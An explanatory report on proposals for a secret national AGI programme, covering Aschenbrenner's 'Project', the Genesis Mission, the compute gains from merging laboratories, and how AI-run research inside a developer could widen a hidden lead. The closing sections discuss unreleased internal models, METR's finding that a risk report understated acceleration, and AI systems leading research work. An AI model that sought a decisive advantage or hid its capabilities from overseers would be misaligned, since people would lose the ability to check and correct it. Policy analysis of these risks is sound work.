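# Closed national AGI programmes: whether secrecy and the exclusion of foreigners could produce a decisive lead

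## What a closed national AGI programme is, and how a lead is measured

In a closed national AGI programme, a state directs the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), keeps the methods and models secret, and excludes foreigners. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. People in the field disagree about where to set that threshold, and developers will reach a lower one sooner.

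The idea reached a wide audience in 2024, mostly as a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Supporters expect such a programme to put the United States far enough ahead of China to settle the contest between them. Critics expect it to slow American research, push China to race harder and fail to keep its secrets.

Developers train an AI model by running a very large body of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The weights are stored in files, so a thief who copies them has the model and needs only hardware to run it. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time, and few developers can pay for the compute to train one. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download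 and run, while others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In Washington the word now has a looser meaning too. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its own usage, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. An American body with the phrase in its name may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence in the older sense. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain this distinction in November, when Meta's chief AI officer warned that the older kind was arriving.

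A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The case for a closed programme depends heavily on the belief that superintelligence would provide one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of a state project, wrote in a summary on the site of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". This prediction about the technology leaves open how long the lead would have to last and what rivals would do in the meantime.

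### Four separate choices

The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" combines four policies that a government can choose separately: state direction, merger of developers, secrecy and exclusion of foreigners. Even the original project did not exclude all foreigners, since British scientists worked on the American bomb.

State direction means a government sets the goals of development and controls enough of the money, contracts or permissions to make developers pursue those goals. State direction does not require secrecy. The Apollo programme was a civilian government effort that NASA ran in public view.

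A merger joins rival developers' researchers, chips and methods in one organisation. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 without government direction. Governments often direct work without merging the organisations that do it. Boeing, for example, built the B-29 bomber for the US military and remained a private company.

A project can keep its methods, its weights or its existence secret. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their leading models private while selling access abroad. For this debate, an open competitor is any developer that publishes methods, releases weights or sells access across borders, so such firms qualify despite their private weights.

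Foreign exclusion means denying foreign firms or nationals access to models, inputs, investment or jobs. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, shut Chinese buyers out of an input, whether or not American developers publish their research. A government can also exclude the nationals of a rival state while admitting those of its allies.

The distinctions matter because each choice affects a lead differently. Direction by itself changes only who makes the decisions. Merger changes how much compute one team can use, secrecy changes how fast rivals learn, and exclusion changes who can help and who feels threatened.

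### The proposals

Aschenbrenner's plan is the most influential. He published it in June 2024 as part of a 165-page essay, having worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The chapter *IV. The Project* forecasts how a government programme would come about. Alarming demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, convince officials that AGI is near. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories may add to the alarm. The leading laboratories then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He expects this to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

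He does not think literal nationalisation is necessary. The relationship could resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. Secrecy would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, reduced freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a facility the US government approves for handling secret intelligence. He would exclude foreigners selectively, with the United States leading a coalition of democracies and enforcing a non-proliferation regime on everyone else. Private companies would take up the civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

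Aschenbrenner's main argument is that no private company can withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that once a rival steals a developer's weights, the developer has no lead. He adds that chief executives should not command what amounts to a weapon, and that competing firms will race through the most dangerous period when they ought to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He believes a lead of months could decide a war, so he thinks time is short.

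These arguments do not all support the same kind of programme. A government could require several separate firms to guard their data centres and vet their staff. The worry about competing firms favours a merger, but Aschenbrenner describes the remedy as coordination, which is weaker than a merger. He also concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent. He presents The Project mainly as a forecast, though he calls it the only sane option.

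In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot create such a programme itself, recommended that Congress establish a Manhattan Project-like programme to develop AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on twelve months of research into how to set up and secure such a project, calls all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If this is right, merging the laboratories would bring spies into the programme unless staff were vetted first. The report accepts that the task would not be easy.

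The main counter-proposal takes Apollo as its model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, agree that the United States should lead in AGI and that a national programme could help. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They want a public, civilian programme that would:

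- spread AI through the economy, with education and with help for small businesses of the kind that agricultural extension offices give farmers;
- pay for civilian uses such as health care and personalised teaching;
- fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China succeeds with one of them;
- build shared data, expand energy supply and support safety and security research;
- conduct diplomacy with China to avoid a militarised race.

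Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about what kind of technology AGI would be. He expects it to be more like nuclear weapons than the internet, so whoever builds it first gains power over the rest. Chessen and Martell expect a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that national power depends on how widely a country applies such a technology. They think the idea of a "wonder weapon" is a mistake that comes from comparing AGI development to the Manhattan Project.

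Chessen and Martell also doubt that secrecy can work. Knowledge of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has spread quickly around the world since 2017, and they conclude that an attempt to keep AGI knowledge secret would probably fail. But Google's researchers published the transformer openly, so its spread is weaker evidence about ideas that a developer keeps secret. Chessen and Martell oppose a secret, centralised programme, but they would still restrict access to some model weights, and they describe expensive models as critical national assets that need protection from theft.

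Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for state control from a different premise, that so dangerous a technology should not be left in the hands of oligarchs. This case for public ownership requires neither secrecy nor a race with China. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, rejects that framing and contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

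### What exists in December 2026

The Genesis Mission, the American programme most openly likened to the Manhattan Project, is a science programme. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House press office's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) instead describes the mission as inspired by Apollo.

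The Department of Energy runs it and must join the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform, then apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order does not instruct the department to build AGI. It includes rules on classification, export control and the vetting of users, so parts of the work may well be secret. It also instructs officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries.

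Japan became the Genesis Mission's first international partner on 4 June 2026, with each government planning to invest $500 million over five years, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams will use American machines and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* quotes Darío Gil, who directs the mission, on serving American scientists and "our collaborators around the world", and reports that research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions.

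The companies contribute to the Genesis Mission without merging. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had put $2.4 billion of tools and compute credits into the mission's consortium, which had about 70 members by November. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but that both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft capped funding for Genesis work in three of the department's offices at roughly $468 million. Chessen and Martell estimate that matching the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's yearly share of the economy would cost about $100 billion today, more than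 200 times the Senate draft's cap.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sounds closer to Aschenbrenner's Project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member. Its job, though, is to coordinate federal policy, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It builds no models, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not function as a research laboratory. The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role, so its report is due at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials intend to leave managing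 risk mainly to industry, and that the force's work may run past the deadline or pass to a government agency.

Later steps followed the same pattern. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November to coordinate enforcement, including against misuse of AI by foreign states. On 3 December administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six signatories of a voluntary accord under which each company supervises itself through internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027.

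China directs its AI firms more firmly, but it has not put them in one organisation either. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then assigned fields to leading companies, with driverless cars going to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. State funds invest in chipmakers, and the Communist Party has organisations inside large private firms. Since August 2023 companies have had to satisfy the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. The state also builds infrastructure, and Chessen and Martell cite plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. Yet the firms compete with one another, and several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released open-weight models that anyone abroad can use.

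The table places these cases on the four choices.

| Case | State direction | Merger | Secrecy | Foreign exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project (proposal) | Strong | Yes, perhaps as a joint venture | Severe | Rivals out, allied democracies in |
| Apollo-style programme (proposal) | Funding and coordination | No | Limited, mainly against theft | No general ban |
| Genesis Mission | Strong within the programme | No | Partial | No, Japan is a partner |
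| Super Intelligence Force | Policy coordination only | No | Builds no models | Not its task |
| China's public system | Strong | No | Low for open-weight models | Partial, with many foreign online services blocked |

No public evidence shows the United States running a closed AGI programme as of December 2026. China's publicly described system does not amount to one either, but public descriptions are poor evidence about classified work in any country. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since it runs to 2028.

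### Measuring a lead

People who claim a lead in AI may mean a capability gap or a calendar lag. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best system is than the follower's at a given moment. The calendar lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the follower improves at a steady pace, the lag equals the gap divided by that pace.

Suppose the leader scores 150 on a test of general ability and the follower scores 140, and each gains 10 points a year. The gap is 10 points and the lag is one year. If both then speed up to 20 points a year and the gap stays at 10 points, the lag falls to six months, and the follower appears to be catching up although it is just as far behind in ability. If the lag instead stays at one year, the gap must have grown to 20 points. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability when progress is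 fast, which is why Aschenbrenner can regard a lead of months as decisive.

If only the leader speeds up, the gap widens. Starting from the same scores, a leader that gains 20 points a year while the follower gains 10 will stand at 170 against 150 after twelve months, with a gap of 20 points and a lag of two years. AI systems that do AI research could have this effect, and the factor by which they speed up that research is called uplift. A follower can also learn from the leader, and the share of the gap it closes this way in a year is called the catch-up rate. At a rate of 40 per cent, applied to the 10-point gap at the start of the year, the follower would gain 4 extra points and end at 154.

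The gap in capability and the lag in time both matter to a government that wants a decisive advantage. The gap determines what the leader can do that the follower cannot, and the lag determines how long the leader has to do it. Observers can directly measure only the gap today, because the lag depends on the follower's future progress. They usually estimate the lag by checking how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, which works only while the pace of progress holds steady.

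Even the gap is hard to measure from outside. Public scores cover only models that independent testers can access, and a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the leader in the example has a private model at 165, the true gap is 25 points, but outsiders measure 10. If the follower also has a private model, at 155, the true gap is 10, but neither side knows this. A closed programme would make this problem permanent, and rivals would have to estimate the gap from chip purchases, electricity use, hiring and similar signs.

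Trump told industry executives on 29 September 2026 that "We have a very big lead", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The remark does not measure the lead in benchmark points or months, and it is unclear what the lead is in. Public scores could not confirm a lead in models that either country withholds from release. Chessen and Martell would look at how widely a country uses AI, and by that measure a secret model that few people may use adds little, however well it scores.

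## What a state gains and loses by pooling its AI developers

A government-backed merger would combine the developers' chips, researchers and methods, and could also bring public money and priority for electricity and building permits. Of these gains, computing power is the easiest to express as months of lead, because outside analysts estimate both how much each laboratory has and how fast the largest training runs grow.

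### How much time pooled compute buys

Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor of g every year, so that after t years it is g^t times as large. A merger that multiplies the largest run by k at once brings the developer to a size it would otherwise have reached when g^t = k. Solving for t gives the time gained:

time gained = ln(k) / ln(g) years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) puts g, the annual growth factor in training compute, at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, doubling the compute of the largest run gains ln(2) / ln(5) = 0.43 years, or about 5 months, and tripling it gains about 8 months. The value of g is less certain for the newest models because data on closed models' training compute is limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

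The size of k depends on how evenly the chips are divided among the laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together they had 6.1 million, about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. With k at about 3.5, a full merger would gain about 9 months. The estimates have wide margins of error. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of its range, k would fall to about 2.8 and the gain to just under 8 months.

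A state could also requisition chips that the laboratories do not use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. That was about 11 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, or 6.5 times OpenAI's capacity. Taking them all would gain the state about 14 months, but it would also shut down much of the commercial cloud and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and YouTube. Some of the chips are also outside the United States.

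| What the state pools | k | Gain if g = 5 | Gain if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal laboratories | 2 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Three equal laboratories | 3 | 8 months | 14 months |
| The five leading American laboratories | 3.5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| All AI chips of the five cloud companies | 6.5 | 14 months | 25 months |

The last column matters because g may fall. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which no developer can do indefinitely. When growth slows, a merger of the same size is equivalent to more months of growth.

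Either way, pooling produces a one-time gain. After the merger there are no more laboratories to add, and the project's largest run grows only as fast as the supply of chips and electricity allows. A rival can pool its developers too. If the leader multiplies its largest run by 3.5 and the rival multiplies its own by 3, the leader's net gain at g = 5 is about one month. The formula depends on how widely a country's chips are spread among firms, not on how many it has. A country with few chips spread over many firms could therefore gain more time by merging them than a country with many chips held by a few firms.

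A nine-month gain in compute would also bring less than nine months of progress in capability. The best score on Epoch's index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so nine months would be worth about 11 points if compute explained all of the rise. But some of the rise came from better methods, which extra chips do not supply by themselves.

### What a national project could train

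Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that a national project that also had public money and priority for electricity could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

They reached this figure in two ways. In one, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the American economy that NASA received at the peak of Apollo. At expected chip prices, a 100-day training run would use 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The other extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gives about 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho expected pooling alone to provide about one year of the two-year gain by multiplying the largest developer's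 compute by 4 or 5, slightly more than the 2025 estimates for the five laboratories imply.

A run of that size in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Power stations larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But American developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could direct enough of it to the project. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, and the Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating.

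Their estimate assumes ample funding and political support. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that some steps must be done in sequence, however many chips a developer owns. For example, developers test a new design at intermediate sizes before committing to a full run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required more human effort than expected.

The end of 2027 is a year away, and companies have already bought the chips without a national project. By the end of 2025, the five cloud companies owned about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and the world's stock had tripled that year. If their holdings only doubled in 2026, they now have more than Berg and Ho's 27 million.

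Gathering the chips for one run would be harder. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to hold 3.7 million by January 2028. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A project that started now would have to split a run of this size across many sites and use chips from several makers, which do not all run the same software.

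Pooling staff and methods should also help, though nobody has measured by how much. Each laboratory now pays for experiments that its competitors have already run, including failed ones, which are rarely published. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so the duplicated work may be expensive. Most of this gain would come only once, when the teams first share their records.

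Priority for electricity and permits could speed up every new data centre, but it does not require a merger. A government can give the same priority to five companies if it is willing to put other users of the grid behind all of them.

### Private and public money

In 2026 the American government is spending far less on AI than private companies are, although advocates of a national project often assume that a state can outspend the private sector.

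| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Apollo's peak yearly share of the economy, applied to today's economy | $244 billion |
| The Manhattan Project's peak yearly share, applied to today's economy | $122 billion |
| Federal agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion |

The company figure comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the two historical figures come from Berg and Ho. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend as much as the Genesis commitments in a little over two days. The comparison is rough because company budgets also pay for Amazon's warehouses and for cloud servers unrelated to AGI, while the public figure leaves out defence and classified budgets. Neither correction is likely to close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

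Private money has limits too. Google, Meta and Amazon spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and the four companies lost $900 billion in market value the day after they reported. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. If investors lose patience, a government could keep construction going through loans or advance purchases while leaving the companies separate.

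Money does not remove every delay either. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

### What a merger would lose

Customers now pay for much of the compute that a merged project would want. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Investors have given the company $141.1 billion since its founding, expecting it to sell widely, and it hoped to raise roughly $100 billion more by listing its shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, including more than half of the 500 largest American companies.

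A project that stopped selling would have to replace this income with taxes. It would free the compute used to serve users, which was about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. Moving that half to research would double a laboratory's research compute, which at g = 5 is worth another 5 months if the largest run doubles too. The project could make this switch only once but would lose the revenue every year. It could also keep selling older models and reserve the best for itself, but it would then be less closed.

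Users supply information as well as money. OpenAI serves around a billion people, whose requests and complaints show where its models fail at ordinary work. A few thousand cleared officials would find fewer faults, and fewer kinds of fault. The loss would be smaller if the models were meant mainly for AI research, because the project's own staff could test them on that.

Some of the staff would leave. People who joined a private company and can find highly paid work elsewhere would be hard to persuade to accept vetting, monitoring and a move to a secure site. Meta offered enormous pay packages to top researchers in 2025, and people close to Anthropic's listing expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make many long-serving employees rich enough to stop working. A government that takes over a company's chips cannot easily make its researchers stay. If the project banned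 foreigners, it would lose more staff, as well as customers.

Competition between laboratories also protects a country against backing the wrong method. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates progress since then at 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for models without this ability. If a merged project missed an advance of that size and a rival found it, the project would fall behind by 8 points a year. Within a year and a half, it would have lost the 11 points that pooling could have gained. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s is often cited as a warning to states against committing to one approach.

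But five companies may not pursue five different approaches. Chessen and Martell point out that private investment leans heavily towards transformers and generative AI, which is why they want public money for the alternatives. A merged project could also have its own teams compete, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once. However, one leadership would decide when to end each attempt, whereas a separate company can carry on with an idea that all its competitors have dismissed.

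After a merger, developers would no longer rush releases to beat domestic competitors, although teams within the project might still compete for chips and credit. They would also lose commercial reasons to sell better models sooner and at lower prices, and to look for faults in one another's systems.

Clearances and procurement rules would slow the work further. The project would lose a month of lead for every month that work stopped, so a nine-month halt to reorganise would cancel the nine months gained by merging the five laboratories. A lasting slowdown is easier to overlook, but at three quarters of the laboratories' former pace the project would lose three months every year, and the whole gain in three years. At half the former pace, it would lose the gain in a year and a half.

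### Whether one project would be faster

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that merging AGI projects would probably not do much to help the United States reach AGI before China. They accept that pooled compute would speed up American work, but weigh this against more bureaucracy, less innovation and two likely Chinese reactions. China might merge its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States could. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Hadshar and Davidson call the note rough and its conclusions tentative. Their main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power.

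The note does not quantify these effects, but under the formula even small ones could outweigh the gain. A Chinese merger of similar proportions would cancel nearly all of it, as would several months of administrative delay.

Forethought identifies two ways this conclusion could be wrong. One is that China might have too few chips to compete. A shortage would limit how far China could expand its training runs, although it would not stop Chinese firms from pooling the chips they have. Chessen and Martell doubt that the shortage is decisive, because China can use older chips in larger numbers and is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

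The American merger could also go unusually well. Governments have suspended normal procedures in wartime, and the Manhattan Project moved quickly. But it had little to disrupt, since no large private bomb programme existed before it. An AGI project would have to reorganise laboratories that are already working at full speed, and do so without losing the people who know how the systems work. Aschenbrenner's defence-contractor arrangement would avoid some of that disruption, but it would also pool less.

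A better argument for pooling is that it would reduce duplicated experiments. If the laboratories spend most of their research compute rediscovering what the others know, a merger would gain more than the size of its largest run suggests. The evidence needed to test this is inside the companies. Even if it is true, the merged project would have to save enough time to make up for any discoveries that separate teams would have made by pursuing conflicting ideas.

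### Whether a merger is inevitable

Some people support a merger because they think it will happen anyway, and they would rather start early and design it well. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness encourages this view by describing a US government that comes to see AGI, "like it or not", as a decisive military technology. Forethought agrees that if a merger were certain, an early, well-designed project would be better than a late one, but disputes that a merger is certain.

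Hadshar and Davidson dispute the argument that rising training costs make a single AGI project inevitable. Higher costs reduce the number of developers who can afford to train AGI, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. American competition law also discourages monopolies.

Events in 2026 fit this reply fairly well. Anthropic's operating loss fell to $693 million in the first half of the year while its revenue grew fourteenfold, so the market can evidently support more than one large developer, although Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened. Compute is also becoming more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years.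 Developers are already pooling some compute through commercial deals. Anthropic rents all of one SpaceX data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. If two developers of equal size end up with most of the chips, a state that merged them would gain only the 5 months that k = 2 gives.

Another argument is that AI will improve itself, and the leader will then pull so far ahead that all power ends up in one project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously but think governments could prevent it. A government could inspect how the leader trains and uses its models, and require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. At g = 5, compute alone takes about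 17 months to grow tenfold. Better methods would shorten that, so the rule would keep the leader less than a year and a half ahead of domestic competitors, though it would also give foreign spies more copies of the weights to steal.

Governments already buy jet engines and electronics from private industry and keep the most sensitive military applications secret. This counts against the last argument, that no government will leave a technology as important as AGI to private firms. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

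## Whether AI-run research would widen a hidden lead

Pooling developers would give a national project a one-time gain. Supporters of a closed programme hope that the lead would then grow by itself, because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an early version of this idea from I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

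The argument that AI-run research would widen a hidden lead in a race between states starts with a developer that trains a model better at AI research than anything its rivals have, and keeps it private. Its staff would use the model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so the next model would arrive sooner. That model, also kept private, would speed up the research further. The rivals would still be doing their research with older models and would improve more slowly, so the developer's lead would grow without their seeing it.

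### What feedback does to the gap and the lag

A simple model shows what the argument implies. Let A be a developer's progress, counted in years of work at the normal pace, and let b be the strength of the feedback:

dA/dt = 1 + bA

If b is zero, a developer makes one year of progress every year. If b is 0.5 a year, each year of progress already made adds half the normal pace, so a developer with two years of progress (A = 2) moves twice as fast as normal. The value 0.5 is an assumption.

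Suppose the rival starts at zero, the leader starts 4 months of progress ahead, and both follow this law with b = 0.5. The gap grows in proportion to e^(bt), so after two years it is 4 × e, or about 11 months of progress.

The calendar lag does not grow. At the start, the rival needs ln(1 + b/3)/b years, or 3.7 months, to reach the leader's then-current level (4 months is a third of a year). Two years later, the leader is 11 months of progress ahead, but the rival still needs 3.7 months because it has sped up too and makes about three months of progress every month.

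The same is true for any value of b. If both developers follow the same law and each one's pace depends only on its own level, the rival reaches every stage a fixed time after the leader. Feedback therefore gives the leader more power over the rival but no more time to use it. By the end of a plan that takes six months to carry out, the rival would already have reached the level of AI the plan relied on.

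The table shows how the result after two years depends on what the rival can do. The leader starts 4 months ahead in every case.

| Case | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback for either | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 4 months | 4 months |
| Same feedback, leader's models private | 4.3 years | 3.4 years | 11 months | 3.7 months |
| Same feedback, rival can use the leader's best model | 4.3 years | 4.0 years | 4 months | 1.2 months |
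| Private models, rival's feedback half as strong | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 21 months | 11 months |

If the leader sells access to its best model, the rival can use it for research and keep pace, so the gap stays at 4 months and the lag shrinks to little more than one month. Keeping the model private prevents that loss of time, but to gain time the leader has to get more out of AI-run research than the rival does, for example by having more chips to run AI researchers and their experiments. Pooled compute could provide that advantage, in which case part of the gain from a merger would last. These figures leave out leaks, which could cancel the widening altogether.

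### How much AI speeds up research now

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees.

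METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

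These figures give a rough idea of b. A developer that starts at the normal pace with b = 0.5 makes 1.3 years of progress in its first year. Making 1.9 years of progress would require a b of about 1.2, or about 1 if AI caused 80 per cent of the extra progress throughout the year. At b = 1, a 4-month gap becomes 30 months after two years, while the lag stays at 3.5 months. But one year of data is too little to tell whether the feedback keeps strengthening or progress jumped once when good coding agents arrived, and a single jump would not widen the gap in this way.

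The estimate of a doubling is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

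Even so, the study gives rare evidence of how much progress a developer can hide by keeping models private. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. By early November, Anthropic's researchers could therefore have spent three or four months using a model that no outsider could buy. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

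Anthropic's public statements did not fully correct that impression. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the details might show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. A state programme would have the same reason to hide such details and would not need to invite METR to review its work.

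METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings do not show how far Anthropic is ahead of anyone. A rival with its own private models may be speeding up just as much.

### Measures of how much work AI does

Anthropic publishes a second measure, the share of its research and development that AI carries out, rated on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" a task, meaning it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. On more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude worked fully autonomously.

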